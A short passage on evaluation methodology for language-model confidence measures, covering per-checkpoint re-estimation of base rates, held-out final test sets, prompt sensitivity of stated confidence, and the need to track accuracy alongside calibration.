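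Each checkpoint needs new samples, a new base rate and a new variance estimate. Success rates from the untrained model would make the floor look higher than it is, and that model's constant would be too easy to beat. Researchers who use these results to choose a checkpoint need a separate set of questions for the final test, because the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

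Changing the prompt is another reason to repeat the tests. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five verbal labels, and the two ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.13. A model that beats the constant with one prompt may therefore fail to beat it with another.

Every round of testing should also measure accuracy, because none of the confidence measures would show that a model has stopped attempting hard questions.
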